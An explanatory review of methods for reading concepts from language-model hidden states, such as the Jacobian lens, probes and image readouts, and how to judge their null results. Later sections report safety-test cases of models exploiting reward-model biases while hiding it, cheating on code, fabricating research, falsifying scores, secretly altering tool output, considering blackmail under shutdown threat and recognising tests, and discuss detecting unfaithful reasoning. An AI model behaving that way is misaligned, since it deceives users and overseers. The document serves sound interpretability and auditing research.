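If none of 25 trials succeeds, the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate is 11 per cent. With eight trials the limit is 31 per cent, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a success. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) usefully reports, with every null result, the smallest effect its measurement could detect.

That limit has to be compared with a threshold set beforehand. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a study of written reasoning in which replacing a hidden state changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next. The final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases with the replacement, compared with 0.3 per cent without it. The paper does not conclude that the final answer is insensitive to that state, because nobody had decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

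To show convincingly that a model doesn't use "spider" in the spider question, swapping "spider" for "ant" should leave the answer at "8". The same swap, at the same layers and positions, should change the answer to "ant" when the model is asked which animal spins webs. Reading the state again after the swap should show that "spider" hasn't returned in a later layer. If such swaps left the leg count unchanged in several hundred questions about different animals, it would be reasonable to conclude that the model's leg counts don't depend on the concept the lens reads. It would then be more likely that the model associates web-spinning directly with the number 8, although it might still hold a copy of "spider" in some other form.

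## When the concept does not appear in the readout

Suppose a model answers "8" to the spider question, but "spider" ranks around 40,000th at every layer and position the experimenter reads. The model may have answered without identifying the animal. Or it may have represented the spider in directions the lens doesn't read, or at a layer or position nobody checked. A concept like "black hole" can also be missed because the vocabulary has no single entry for it. All of these cases produce the same poor rank, so telling them apart takes further experiments.

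### Counting characters without number words

A language model that continues text with a fixed line width must track the length of the current line, even though it receives tokens and not characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model adds up token lengths and stores the running count as a position along a curve in the space of hidden states. Attention heads then transform this curve to estimate how much room is left on the line. Interventions supported this account.

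*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test of whether the Jacobian lens shows such a count. The model read a short passage of several lines and received one of three requests. The researchers counted the positions at which a two-digit number or number word reached the top three. They then repeated each task with a swap that replaced the numbers 40 to 49 with 60 to 69 at every position. These are the results for one passage:

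| Request | Positions with number words | Original output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 0 | Line break at about the right column | Same line break |
| Report the character count | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | More than 20 | F | S |

The "F" stands for "forty-six", and any number in the sixties begins with "S". The model never outputs a number in this last task, so the number words in the readout can't be its upcoming output.

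Across 11 passages, the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. Number words were essentially absent from the readout when it continued the text and most common when it needed the first letter. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model wraps lines automatically and forms word-like representations of the count only when it has to report it or reason with it.

The model wrapped lines correctly with no number words in the readout, which is the best evidence that it can use a concept the readout doesn't show. The failed swap adds little, because the state contained almost nothing to exchange. The Spanish passage was a better test of whether the model uses a concept, since "Spanish" did appear in the readout. Number words may also have been the wrong words to look for, because the decision to break a line depends on how much room is left.

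*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) gives evidence from another model, Llama-3.1-8B, that such a count can be present and necessary. The average hidden states for different counts lay along a helix-like curve. At layer 5 of 32, removing the three directions that contained this curve made the line breaks much less accurate at every width tested. Vocabulary lenses give mostly noise that early in a model, so a lens would probably have missed this count even if it had been stored as a word. A concept can therefore rank badly for several reasons at once.

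### Properties the model uses but does not name

The same thing happens with grammar. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model the same passage after asking it either to give the next word, which required sensitivity to a property such as tense, or to name that property. The question had to come first to affect how the model processed the passage, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

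In one example, the passage called for an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model gave "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" reached the top ten at any position in the passage. When the model was asked for the next word's part of speech instead, such words reached the top ten at three positions. Examples with tense, spelling, register, grammatical number and tone gave similar results. In every case the model's next word fitted the property, so the model was using the property under both questions.

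A larger experiment used 24 texts for each of four properties, including tense and programming language. The researchers built a probe for each property from average hidden states and removed the part of the probe that lens vectors could reproduce. Real past-tense sentences raised the tense probe by about six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the ranking. Telling the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense raised "past" in the readout but hardly moved the probe.

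A bad rank for "past" is very weak evidence that the model hasn't recognized the tense. It is safer to infer that a concept is missing when the model has to work it out and then reason from it, as with "spider", but how much safer depends on where such concepts lie in the hidden state.

### How much of a concept the lens can read

Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to "Tell me about" a concept, recorded its hidden state just before the reply, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the resulting vector with a combination of 16 lens vectors, which accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of its variance.

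That small share can still be enough for a good rank. A part with 6.5 per cent of the variance has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.065}$, or about 0.25, with the whole vector. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016.

The researchers then tested which part of the vector matters when the model names a concept. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. They then swapped its choice for another item, using each part of the vector separately and keeping the changes equal in size. Swapping the lens-aligned part brought the new item into the model's top five answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder and 88 per cent for the original lens vectors. The remainder's small effect disappeared when they held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values.

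The split was less extreme on the two-step questions described earlier, where the remainder alone still changed 28 per cent of answers. With the lens coordinates held fixed, it changed 6 per cent.

A model can represent a concept that does not appear in the readout, because most of the concept's vector lies outside the part the lens reads. On two-step questions, the concept's absence from the readout is better evidence that the model does not use it than that the model does not represent it, because most of the concept's effect on the answer passes through lens directions.

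Even that weaker inference needs care, because Gurnee and colleagues held fixed the coordinates of all the tokens in the lens-aligned part, not just the one that names the concept. A model might represent a spider through a combination of related words while "spider" itself ranks poorly. The 28 per cent also fell to 6 only because the intervention stopped later layers from writing the concept into lens directions. A concept can therefore be missing from the readout at one layer, appear a few layers later, and affect the answer from there.

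### Concepts with longer names

Gurnee and colleagues used 126 questions to test hidden concepts whose names were one to four tokens long. The Jacobian lens's success rate fell sharply as the names got longer, and averaging the scores of a name's tokens didn't help. Their template lens did about equally well at every length. It could also make swaps that single tokens could not. When they used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed from Russian to German. But the template lens can find only words on a list drawn up in advance, in this case of about 12,700.

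The Concept Lens, from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, doesn't need a fixed list. It takes promising tokens from an ordinary lens, such as "black", and has the model complete them into phrases, such as "black hole". To score a phrase, it prompts the model to remember that phrase while reading "The capital of France is Paris". The hidden states from this unrelated sentence give a vector for the phrase. The lens then compares this vector with the hidden state being examined.

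In a test of 2,400 questions on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the Concept Lens ranked the right phrase in the top ten on 36.6 per cent of questions when it started from the Jacobian lens, and on 54.5 per cent when it started from the R-lens, a variant designed to work better in early layers. The template lens did so on 21.7 per cent. The models and questions were the same each time, so many of the misses must have come from the readout.

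Most of the remaining failures happened because the method never proposed the right phrase. When the researchers added it to the candidates, the success rate rose to 80–99 per cent, depending on the model and the lens. In a spider-type test, the experimenter knows the concept in advance and can always add it. The candidates should then include comparable phrases such as "neutron star", because a question about gravity and light might raise the rank of any astronomy phrase. Some misses could remain even with a perfect readout because, as the paper notes, a model need not represent the concept a question implies.

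### Finding the right position

A concept can be in the readout at one token and gone a few tokens later. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model lists of 80 unrelated words and checked the readout at each comma. Across all the layers examined, only about six of the words read so far were in the top 25, and a single layer had just one or two. When a list changed from animals to colours, the colours replaced the animals in the readout almost immediately. The model could still retrieve the animals through attention, but someone checking only the later positions would have missed them.

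Tasks can also compete for the same position. In another experiment, the model copied a sentence while thinking about citrus fruits and working out 3² − 2. In one example, the fruit appeared in the readout at one copied token and the arithmetic answer at another. Across trials, when one of the two was among the top ten words at a token, the other was also there only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent in a shuffled control.

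Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, propose a way to choose where to look. They take a set of words related to a topic and add up the probabilities that the Jacobian lens gives them at one layer and position. The logarithm of this sum is the topic's loudness:

$$\text{loudness} = \log \sum_{v \in V_s} p_\ell(v),$$

where $V_s$ is the set of words and $p_\ell(v)$ is the lens's probability for word $v$ at layer $\ell$.

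One experiment compared trained probes with the Jacobian lens on GPT-OSS-20B as it reasoned through simple mazes, using 446 direction-related tokens. At each position, the model was forced to choose a move, and probes were trained to predict that choice from the hidden state. At the loudest positions of the loudest layer, a linear probe was right 80 per cent of the time and a small neural network 86 per cent. The Jacobian lens, choosing whichever of the four moves it scored highest, was right only 26.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

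The lens could show that the model was processing directions without showing which direction it would choose. A poor rank for "left" would then be a reason to train a probe at that position.

Probes did better at loud positions than at random ones in every layer, by 12 to 16 percentage points. At the chosen layer, the advantage remained after Dimofte and colleagues excluded direction words and their neighbours, so it didn't come only from places where the model had written words like "left". Choosing a layer by loudness was not clearly better than taking the middle one. The evidence covers two models in one kind of maze. Results for a second topic, the layout of the maze, were inconclusive because the probes could barely decode it.

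### Pictures instead of words

Models that can both answer questions and generate images allow another kind of readout. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, take the hidden state at a word, rescale it, and insert it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". The model then generates an image, and three other models judge whether it shows the expected object. At least two of three attempts must succeed.

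One question was how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The table shows how many questions each readout succeeded on, first at the last word of the description ("webs" in this example) and then at the best later token and layer. A text lens succeeded if the object's name reached the top ten.

| Model | Last word: pictures | Last word: logit lens | Last word: Jacobian lens | Later: pictures | Later: logit lens | Later: Jacobian lens |
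|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 10/15 | 0/15 | 1/15 | 5/15 | 5/15 | 5/15 |
| Show-o2 | 10/15 | 0/15 | 0/15 | 12/15 | 7/15 | 8/15 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 10/14 | 0/14 | 4/14 | 13/14 | 13/14 | 14/14 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 8/12 | 1/12 | – | 1/12 | 8/12 | – |

At the last word, far more of the objects could be identified from pictures than from text lenses. But the comparison used the layer that worked best for drawing, layer 8 of 28 in BAGEL, where text lenses tend to fail anyway. The layers after the insertion may also derive "spider" from "an animal that spins webs", so the picture might show a concept that wasn't yet in the inserted state.

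Show-o2 largely avoids this second problem because its insertion point is the last layer, which leaves very little room for further inference. Text lenses mostly show the next token at that depth, which would explain why they found nothing. The Show-o2 result is therefore good evidence that a state can contain an object even when the object's name ranks poorly. The results at later tokens are a reason not to rely on pictures alone. In HunyuanImage-3.0, the logit lens found eight objects at those tokens, while the pictures showed only one.

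Show-o2 also provides a good example of a null result with a control. Pictures drawn from the state just before the answer showed the hidden object on 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 and on none at layer 27. The method could draw all 15 objects at both layers when a plain sentence named them, so it still worked at layer 27 and something about the states before the answer had changed. Braun and colleagues still caution that failing to draw a concept doesn't establish that the state lacks it.

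### Descriptions in sentences

Patchscopes inserts a hidden state into a model and has the model describe it. The description can give longer names and show how concepts relate, which a ranked list of tokens can't. But the model may also fill gaps with familiar associations, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* cites later work showing that these can override what the inserted state contains. For example, if a state encodes only webs, the model might mention a spider because the two words often occur together.

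Natural-language autoencoders use two trained models. One describes a hidden state in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Because the two are trained together, the second can come to rely on invented details in the descriptions. The oracle lens of Gurnee and colleagues reduces this risk by training the reconstructing model first and then freezing it. On the transcript where the Jacobian lens gave only "black", the oracle lens gave "blackmail him by revealing". On average, its descriptions accounted for only 31 per cent of the rescaled variance in Claude Haiku 4.5's states. It also takes a lot of computation, an estimated 2,000 to 4,000 processor-hours for one layer of an open model.

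Disagreements between these decoders and a lens can be hard to settle. In one conversation, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. An autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model took the user to be Russian before it reached the word "vodka", but the Jacobian lens showed no Russian-related words at those early positions. Either the lens missed the concept or the autoencoder described one that wasn't there, perhaps because of what it had learned in training about such conversations. The comparison that included this case counted the autoencoder's findings as correct, so it can't show which explanation is right. It is safer to treat an autoencoder's description as a hypothesis and test it with a probe or a swap.

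### Telling the explanations apart

The experimenter should begin with a positive control, a prompt that requires the model to name the same concept. For the spider question, this could be "The name of the animal that spins webs is". The experimenter should take the readout at "webs" in both prompts, because at "is" the control's readout would mostly show the upcoming answer.

If the model says "spider" in the control but the word doesn't appear in the readout at "webs", its absence from the leg question is little evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept there. The experimenter can try a different lens, other forms of the word, and other layers and positions. It is best to make these choices on separate trial questions.

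If "spider" does appear in the control, its rank there gives a standard for the leg question at the same layer. Raw score sizes are a poor basis for comparing layers. As *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) points out, multiplying a layer's states by any positive number $a$ and having the next layer undo this leaves the model's output unchanged. The lens matrix shrinks by the same factor:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{a}J_\ell\right)(a\,h_\ell) = J_\ell h_\ell.$$

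The ranking therefore stays the same, while the size of the lens vectors depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

The control questions also help show how much a miss should count. Let $s$ be the chance that the readout shows a concept the model represents, and $f$ the chance that it shows one the model doesn't represent. After a miss,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1-s}{1-f},$$

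where the odds are those that the model represents the concept. Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident beforehand, which means odds of 4 to 1, and $f$ is close to zero. If the readout finds 90 per cent of represented concepts, a miss lowers that confidence to 29 per cent. If it finds only half of them, the confidence is still 67 per cent.

Control questions probably make $s$ look too high, because asking the model to name a concept can bring it into the readout, as happened with the character counts. A better estimate comes from other two-step questions where an intervention has already shown that the model uses the hidden step.

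A trained probe can then look for the concept in a form that the lens doesn't read. The training prompts should imply spiders in many different ways, without always mentioning webs, or the probe may learn to detect "webs". It also has to work on new control questions before a negative result means anything. The table gives the best explanation when "spider" is missing from the readout on the leg question:

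| "spider" in the control readout | Probe on the leg question | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Finds it | The readout misses this concept |
| No | Doesn't find it | Undecided, because the layer or position may be wrong |
| Yes | Finds it | The model represents it here in a form the lens doesn't read |
| Yes | Doesn't find it | The model probably didn't form it, at least at this position |

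In the third case, the model may be counting legs without using word-like representations, or it may hold the concept without using it. To find out, the experimenter can swap "spider" for "ant" along the probe's direction while holding the lens coordinates for both animals and their related words fixed in all later layers. If the answer still changes to "6", the model can use the concept without those lens directions. If the answer changes only when the lens coordinates are not held fixed, the effect depends on them, and the experimenter should look for "spider" again in later layers and at later positions.

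## Reading models whose hidden content is not known in advance

The spider test works because the experimenter knows to look for "spider". Someone investigating why a model lied to a user doesn't know which word to look for, so they must decide what, if anything, the top-ranked tokens at every layer and position mean. When the target word is known, the main danger is that it ranks well by chance. In an open-ended search, some word always ranks first, and a person can usually find a plausible explanation for it.

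### What a list of words suggests

After Anthropic announced the Jacobian lens, people tried it on open models and compared results in an online forum. One discussion concerned a Qwen model's readout on a yes-or-no question about its own alignment (whether its aims match what people intend). The readout included "absolutely", which one commenter pointed out only adds emphasis, so it could equally be a yes or the start of "absolutely not". The readout also included "unequiv", probably a piece of "unequivocal", which can strengthen either answer too.

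Another commenter read layers 18 to 63 one at a time. Expressions of incredulity came first, then words of denial, then adverbs such as "honestly" and "genuinely". "Yes" appeared around layers 45 to 52, then disappeared. Most layers seemed to contain denial, but someone who read only the layers with "yes" could have reported the opposite.

Further study of the same list can't show whether "absolutely" stood for assent or only marked emphasis. One commenter suggested asking the model the opposite question. Words of denial should then replace "absolutely" if it stood for assent, but it should appear both times if it only marked emphasis. A readout for longer phrases could also be used to compare "absolutely not" with "absolutely yes" directly.

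Even when a word's meaning is clear, its rank doesn't show what the model is doing with the concept. "Fraud" might rank high because the model is reading about fraud, suspects someone of it, plans to commit it, or has considered it and decided against it. One commenter compared this to a law-abiding police officer, who would often think about crime because the job is to notice opportunities for it. Some words may also be unrelated to the prompt. Forum users found the same kinds of words in early layers whatever the topic, which is unsurprising because the lens is noisy there.

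In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The concept appeared in the readout anyway, and so did "damn". The presence of "damn" doesn't establish that the model noticed its failure and was annoyed, though it is easy to read it that way.

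Gurnee and colleagues tested 40 concepts, and "damn" reached the top five on 82 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent in the same model before its training as an assistant. Words beginning with "fail" did so on 93 per cent of trials, compared with 17 per cent before that training. Neither kind of word appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. These controls show that the words depend on the instruction and on the assistant training. They don't show that the words are a reaction to failing, because the forbidden concept appeared on nearly every trial, leaving almost no successes to compare with the failures. Gurnee and colleagues call their interpretation tentative for much the same reason.

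### Models trained to have a secret

Researchers can check whether a reading is correct if someone has trained the secret into the model. Gurnee and colleagues used two such models, which other researchers had built to study misbehaviour.

One of the models had learned that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, have fixed biases. For example, they supposedly prefer recipes with chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. The model had also learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues read the lens at the start of its replies to three kinds of prompt: neutral ones (such as "What is 17 times 23?"), ones that touched on a bias (such as a request for a banana bread recipe), and questions about the model itself.

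"Reward" and "bias" appeared in the top 25 on all three kinds of prompt. In a comparison model without the hidden objective, neither word appeared on any prompt. With the logit lens, neither word appeared even in the model with the objective, so the result depended on the choice of lens.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda is very impressed by this case, because discovering the objective had originally taken many researchers a while. But the test wasn't blind, since Gurnee and colleagues knew which two words to count. An auditor would have had to pick them out from the other top words, which were mostly "ai", "chat", "assistant", "bot" and "prompt". The comparison model makes that much easier, because an auditor can ignore any word that is among the top words for both models, but someone who has only the finished model can't do this.

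The second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It was trained first on documents describing ways to cheat, then with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where it began to cheat, and finally with safety training that only partly removed the problem. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model from each stage 40 ordinary programming prompts, began its reply with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" among the ten highest-ranked words at that position. When the task was to check credit-card numbers, such words dominated the readout at all three stages. A clean comparison model gave "code", "request" and "prompt".

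The paper's description of these words as a representation of deceptive intent is doubtful, because they were already common after training on the documents alone, before reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. Training on many documents about cheating in code could lead a model to associate programming requests with cheating, whatever it intends to do. The count rose with reinforcement learning and fell with safety training, so it follows the behaviour to some extent. The words are good evidence that the model's training included something about deception and code, but much weaker evidence that the model meant to deceive the person who asked about credit cards.

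Nanda raises the concern that training a model on a narrow subject may make it represent that subject all the time, so a secret planted this way could be unusually easy to read. A model that learned a bad goal during ordinary, varied training might not represent that goal so constantly.

Neither result was tested with an intervention. For the first model, an obvious test would be to ablate the representations of "reward" and "bias" and check whether the model still adds chocolate to the banana bread recipe.

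### Audits of Claude

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to transcripts from safety tests of Anthropic's models, in which nobody had planted a secret. They supported only one of their readings with an intervention.

| Case | Model | Some of the words in the readout | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated search results | Claude Opus 4.5 | fake, injection, fraud | None |
| Blackmail test: recognizing a test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | fake, fictional | Ablation |
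| Blackmail test: considering coercion | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | leverage, threatening | None |
| Inventing a software flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | panic, fake | None |
| Falsifying a performance score | Claude Opus 4.6 | manipulation, realistic | None |
| Secretly correcting a tool's output | Claude Opus 4.6 | hiding, secret | None |
| Passing off its own approval as a person's | Claude Opus 4.6 | fake, fraud, unsafe | None |

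In the first case, an auditing program told Opus 4.5 to search for whatever interested it, and the model looked up recent research on interpretability. The program returned fake search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team and released unsafe models. The model ignored these results and reported made-up research progress instead. From the transcript alone, the model appears to be hiding bad news about its maker.

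The readout inside the search results contained "fake", "prompt", "injection" and "poison". These words suggested another explanation, that the model may have taken the results for a prompt injection, which is text planted in a model's input to manipulate it. "Fake" alone could also have referred to what the model was about to invent, but "prompt" and "injection" together are much more specific. Nanda would not have thought of this explanation on first reading the transcript, and counts the case as strong support for using the lens to generate hypotheses.

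The explanation may be wrong, because the model could have suspected an injection but omitted the results for another reason. An experimenter could test the explanation by ablating those words and checking whether the model then discusses the results, or by replacing the results with believable ones and checking whether the words disappear.

The four Opus 4.6 cases are harder to judge because the misconduct is visible in the transcripts. Anyone who knows that the model is inventing a flaw will find "fake" and "panic" meaningful. We would need to know how often those words appear when the model is working honestly to tell how much they add. In the secret correction case, "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned the wrong output. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the instructions, which described the tool calls as private.

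The readout for the falsified score may have an even simpler explanation. A forum commenter noticed that words such as "realistic" and "improved" looked like guesses at the model's next words, and "improved" was the next one. Gurnee and colleagues take "realistic" as a likely sign of an intention to make the invented data look plausible. Both could be true, but a word the model is about to write is weak evidence of a hidden intention.

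### The blackmail test

In the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal", then "survival" and "shutdown". Just before the model's turn to respond, the lens showed "threatening" and "murder". The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests that the model recognized the situation as artificial.

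To test that last reading, Gurnee and colleagues chose 28 tokens that clearly referred to artificiality, such as "scenario", "simulation" and "mock", from the top 20 of the readouts on six versions of the test. They ablated the tokens' lens vectors at every position and ran each version 30 times:

| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model wrote that this was a test | 71% | 3% |
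| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

They conclude that recognizing the test was one cause of the model's good behaviour. It wasn't the only cause, since the model still refused to blackmail in most runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

Nanda doubts that the ablation shows this much. Removing the vector for "test" or "scenario" makes the model less likely to write such words, and what it writes in its reasoning affects what it does next. It may therefore have attempted blackmail because it never wrote "this is a test", even if it had recognized the test.

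The runs without ablation offer a partial check. In about 52 of them, the model did not write that it was being tested, and it never attempted blackmail. If leaving the statement out were enough to produce the 7 per cent rate seen after ablation, the chance of no attempts in 52 runs would be

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{13}{180}\right)^{52} \approx 0.02.$$

Nanda also mentions these runs as a reason to expect some real effect. But they weren't a random sample, and may have come mostly from versions of the test in which the model was less likely to blackmail anyone.

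A cleaner experiment would leave the hidden states alone and only prevent the model from writing the 28 tokens. If blackmail rose just as much, Nanda's explanation would be enough. If it stayed near zero, the hidden representation would have to affect the model's behaviour in some way other than through the words it writes. Ablating 28 unrelated tokens would also help, since removing that many directions at every position could disturb the model's judgement in other ways.

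The other interpretation, that the model considered coercion, shows why the police officer comparison matters. "Leverage" and "threatening" ranked high, but the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs without ablation. A monitor that flagged those words would have flagged the model even though it then behaved well.

### Counting words from a fixed list

Researchers can reduce the risk of reading a story into the results by choosing which words to look for in advance. They fix a list of words for a whole category, such as falsehood, and count how many reach the top of the readout, so they don't need to know the specific hidden concept. A long list will produce more hits by chance, so the count means little without a comparison.

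Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used such a count to examine whether a model accepts a false claim or only responds as if it were true. They trained Qwen3-8B on invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated false claims as true, each preceded by a tag stating its claim. They wanted the model to accept any claim in the tag, including new ones such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas.

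A model trained this way will often answer as if the claim were true, but a model that is just following instructions might do the same. Sutradhar and Roger therefore made a list of 15 English words, such as "false" and "mistaken", and 35 Chinese terms with related meanings. Using a Jacobian lens, they counted how many of the top ten tokens were on the list and averaged the count over layers 16 to 28. They measured this at the end of the tag, where every model has read the same text.

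| Model | Claim in the tag | Average number of falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on this one false claim | False | 0.006 |
| Trained on a different false claim | False | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged claims | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept tagged claims | True | 0.010 |

The original model's readout clearly separated false claims from true ones, which shows that the list works on that model. After training, the difference almost disappeared. Training could have changed the hidden states so much that a lens fitted to the original model no longer worked, so Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model. With the new lenses, the difference was still at most 0.004.

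They take this as a sign that the trained model doesn't internally treat the claim as false. But this conclusion rests on missing words, and the earlier cases of tense and line length showed that a model can use information that doesn't appear in its readout. The training itself could also explain why the words are missing. The lens measures how disposed a model is to say a word, and the training documents contained no doubt about the tagged claim. Training on them would make the model less disposed to say "false" after a tag, whether or not it still distinguished true claims from false ones in some other form.

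When Sutradhar and Roger put false statements in the instructions without a tag, the trained models' counts were 0.31 to 0.34, compared with 1.74 for the original model. With the tag, the trained models' counts were 0.00 to 0.01. The trained models could evidently still recognize some falsehoods, and the tag either stopped them from doing so or stopped the recognition from reaching the readout. Two tests could help distinguish these explanations. One is to train and test a probe for truth on tagged claims. The other is to check whether "Ottawa" still ranks well after the claim about New York, much as the Minerva study looked for true words behind false answers.

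The models' behaviour gives the count some support. Sutradhar and Roger challenged each model twice about its claim. The original model still held to the false claim in 0.6 per cent of conversations, the trained model in 47 per cent, and a version trained further not to cite the tag as its source in 55 per cent. This last version kept claims with more falsity words less often (correlation −0.37), but the version without the extra training showed no such relationship (+0.03). The count therefore separates the original model from the trained ones much more reliably than it predicts which claims a trained model will keep.

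### Learning the words from examples

Researchers can learn a list from labelled examples instead of writing one by hand. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, did this to detect unfaithful reasoning, meaning written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. In one of their datasets, BonaFide, every answer follows a misleading hint. The reasoning counts as faithful if it discloses that the model relied on the hint and unfaithful if it conceals this.

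They took pairs of faithful and unfaithful texts on the same question and averaged the differences between their hidden states, separately for each layer and each fifth of the text. Then they found the words whose lens vectors aligned most closely with those differences. They scored each new text on how closely its hidden states aligned with the chosen words, where in the layers and the text this happened, and how it changed. A simple classifier used these scores to judge whether the text was faithful.

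The table gives averages over five datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful texts, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from lens vectors | 74.9% | 73.7% |
| Following the answer's probability through the text | 65.5% | 61.1% |
| Probe on the last token of the reasoning | 63.7% | 64.4% |
| Small language model as judge | 57.5% | 50.2% |

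The lens-based method leads the probe by about ten percentage points, but it had the advantage of using many layers, while the probe read only one (layer 10 of 36 in Qwen and layer 9 of 32 in Llama). On BonaFide with Qwen, a probe scored slightly higher than the lens-based method on another measure, AUROC (0.898 against 0.883). AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen example of one kind a higher score than a randomly chosen example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

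It is also unclear how much the words themselves contribute to the classification. A score for alignment with "assess" measures the hidden state along one direction, and a few hundred random directions might give the classifier similar information. Running the classifier with random directions in place of the lens vectors would test this. The words that separated the BonaFide texts best included "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess", none of which obviously means honesty. Wang and colleagues sorted the selected words by hand into four groups, such as "Context" and "Checking", and suggest that unfaithful reasoning drifts from the task early. Their explanation is plausible, but it again depends on interpreting a list of words.

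This detector is also limited in a more basic way in what it can show about secrets. Llama 3.1 8B wrote some of the reasoning, but most of it came from models other than the two whose hidden states the detector used. When another model wrote a text, the reading model's hidden states can't contain information that the writing model had but left out, so the detector mostly measures how one model responds to another's text. In BonaFide, readers can also tell from the text itself whether it acknowledges using the hint. The most informative baseline would therefore be a classifier given only the text.

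### Hidden hint-following

A forum commenter ran a test with that kind of baseline, using hidden states from the model that had made the choice. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered multiple-choice questions about counting, digit sums and remainders, each with a hint pointing to a wrong option. It sometimes followed the hint and sometimes worked out the right answer. The commenter kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning didn't mention the hint.

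The commenter used two phrasings of the hint to choose a list of words, including "mysterious" and "suspicious". The commenter then tested the list on 282 examples with three other phrasings, reading the Jacobian lens at layer 20.

| Test | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lens, new phrasings | 0.746 | 0.685–0.802 |
| Text classifier based on word counts | 0.690 | – |
| Lens, after removing the written reasoning | 0.620 | 0.553–0.687 |
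| Lens, same questions without hints | 0.591 | 0.532–0.659 |

The lens did better than the text classifier, but not by the margin the commenter had set in advance. The commenter concluded that the lens looks good for generating hypotheses but is unproven as a detector, which seems fair. The lens's score of 0.746 is modest. If the scores for both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the cases where the model resisted the hint would catch only about 24 per cent of the cases where it followed the hint, compared with about 17 per cent for the text classifier.

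The last row is a control in which the commenter removed the hints but kept each question's original label, which recorded whether the model had followed the hint when there was one. With no hint to follow, a lens that detected only hint-following should score 0.5. The commenter described the result of 0.591 as chance and took it as evidence that the lens doesn't produce false signs of concealment.

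But the control score of 0.591 is above chance. Its interval excludes 0.5, and if the true value were 0.5, a result this far away would occur in only about 1 in 200 tests. Something about the questions must therefore predict whether the model will follow a hint. Difficulty is the obvious candidate, because a model that can't solve a problem is probably more likely to follow a hint, and words like "mysterious" might also rank higher on hard problems. This effect probably accounts for part of the 0.746. The score after removing the written reasoning, 0.620, is so close to the control that the same effect could account for most of what remained.

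The control doesn't measure false alarms either. AUROC depends only on the order of scores within a set of examples, so it would stay the same if every question without a hint received a very high score. To find the rate of false alarms, the commenter would have to fix a threshold and count how many questions without hints score above it.

### Suggesting a hypothesis and confirming one

Gurnee and colleagues propose the lens as a tool to screen for misaligned behaviour that training has put into a model. They warn that a sufficiently practised form of misbehaviour might bypass word-like representations, as routine line-wrapping does, and they don't claim that all strategic reasoning passes through them. If misbehaviour did bypass them, a readout with no signs of it would be poor evidence that the model is safe.

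The lens seems clearly useful to Nanda for suggesting explanations that an investigator hadn't considered, but less useful for confirming them. Nanda expects many false positives and would use it early in an investigation, treating a suspicious word as some evidence and a reason to look further. If the lens suggested that a model had recognized a test without saying so, Nanda would consider this moderately more likely.

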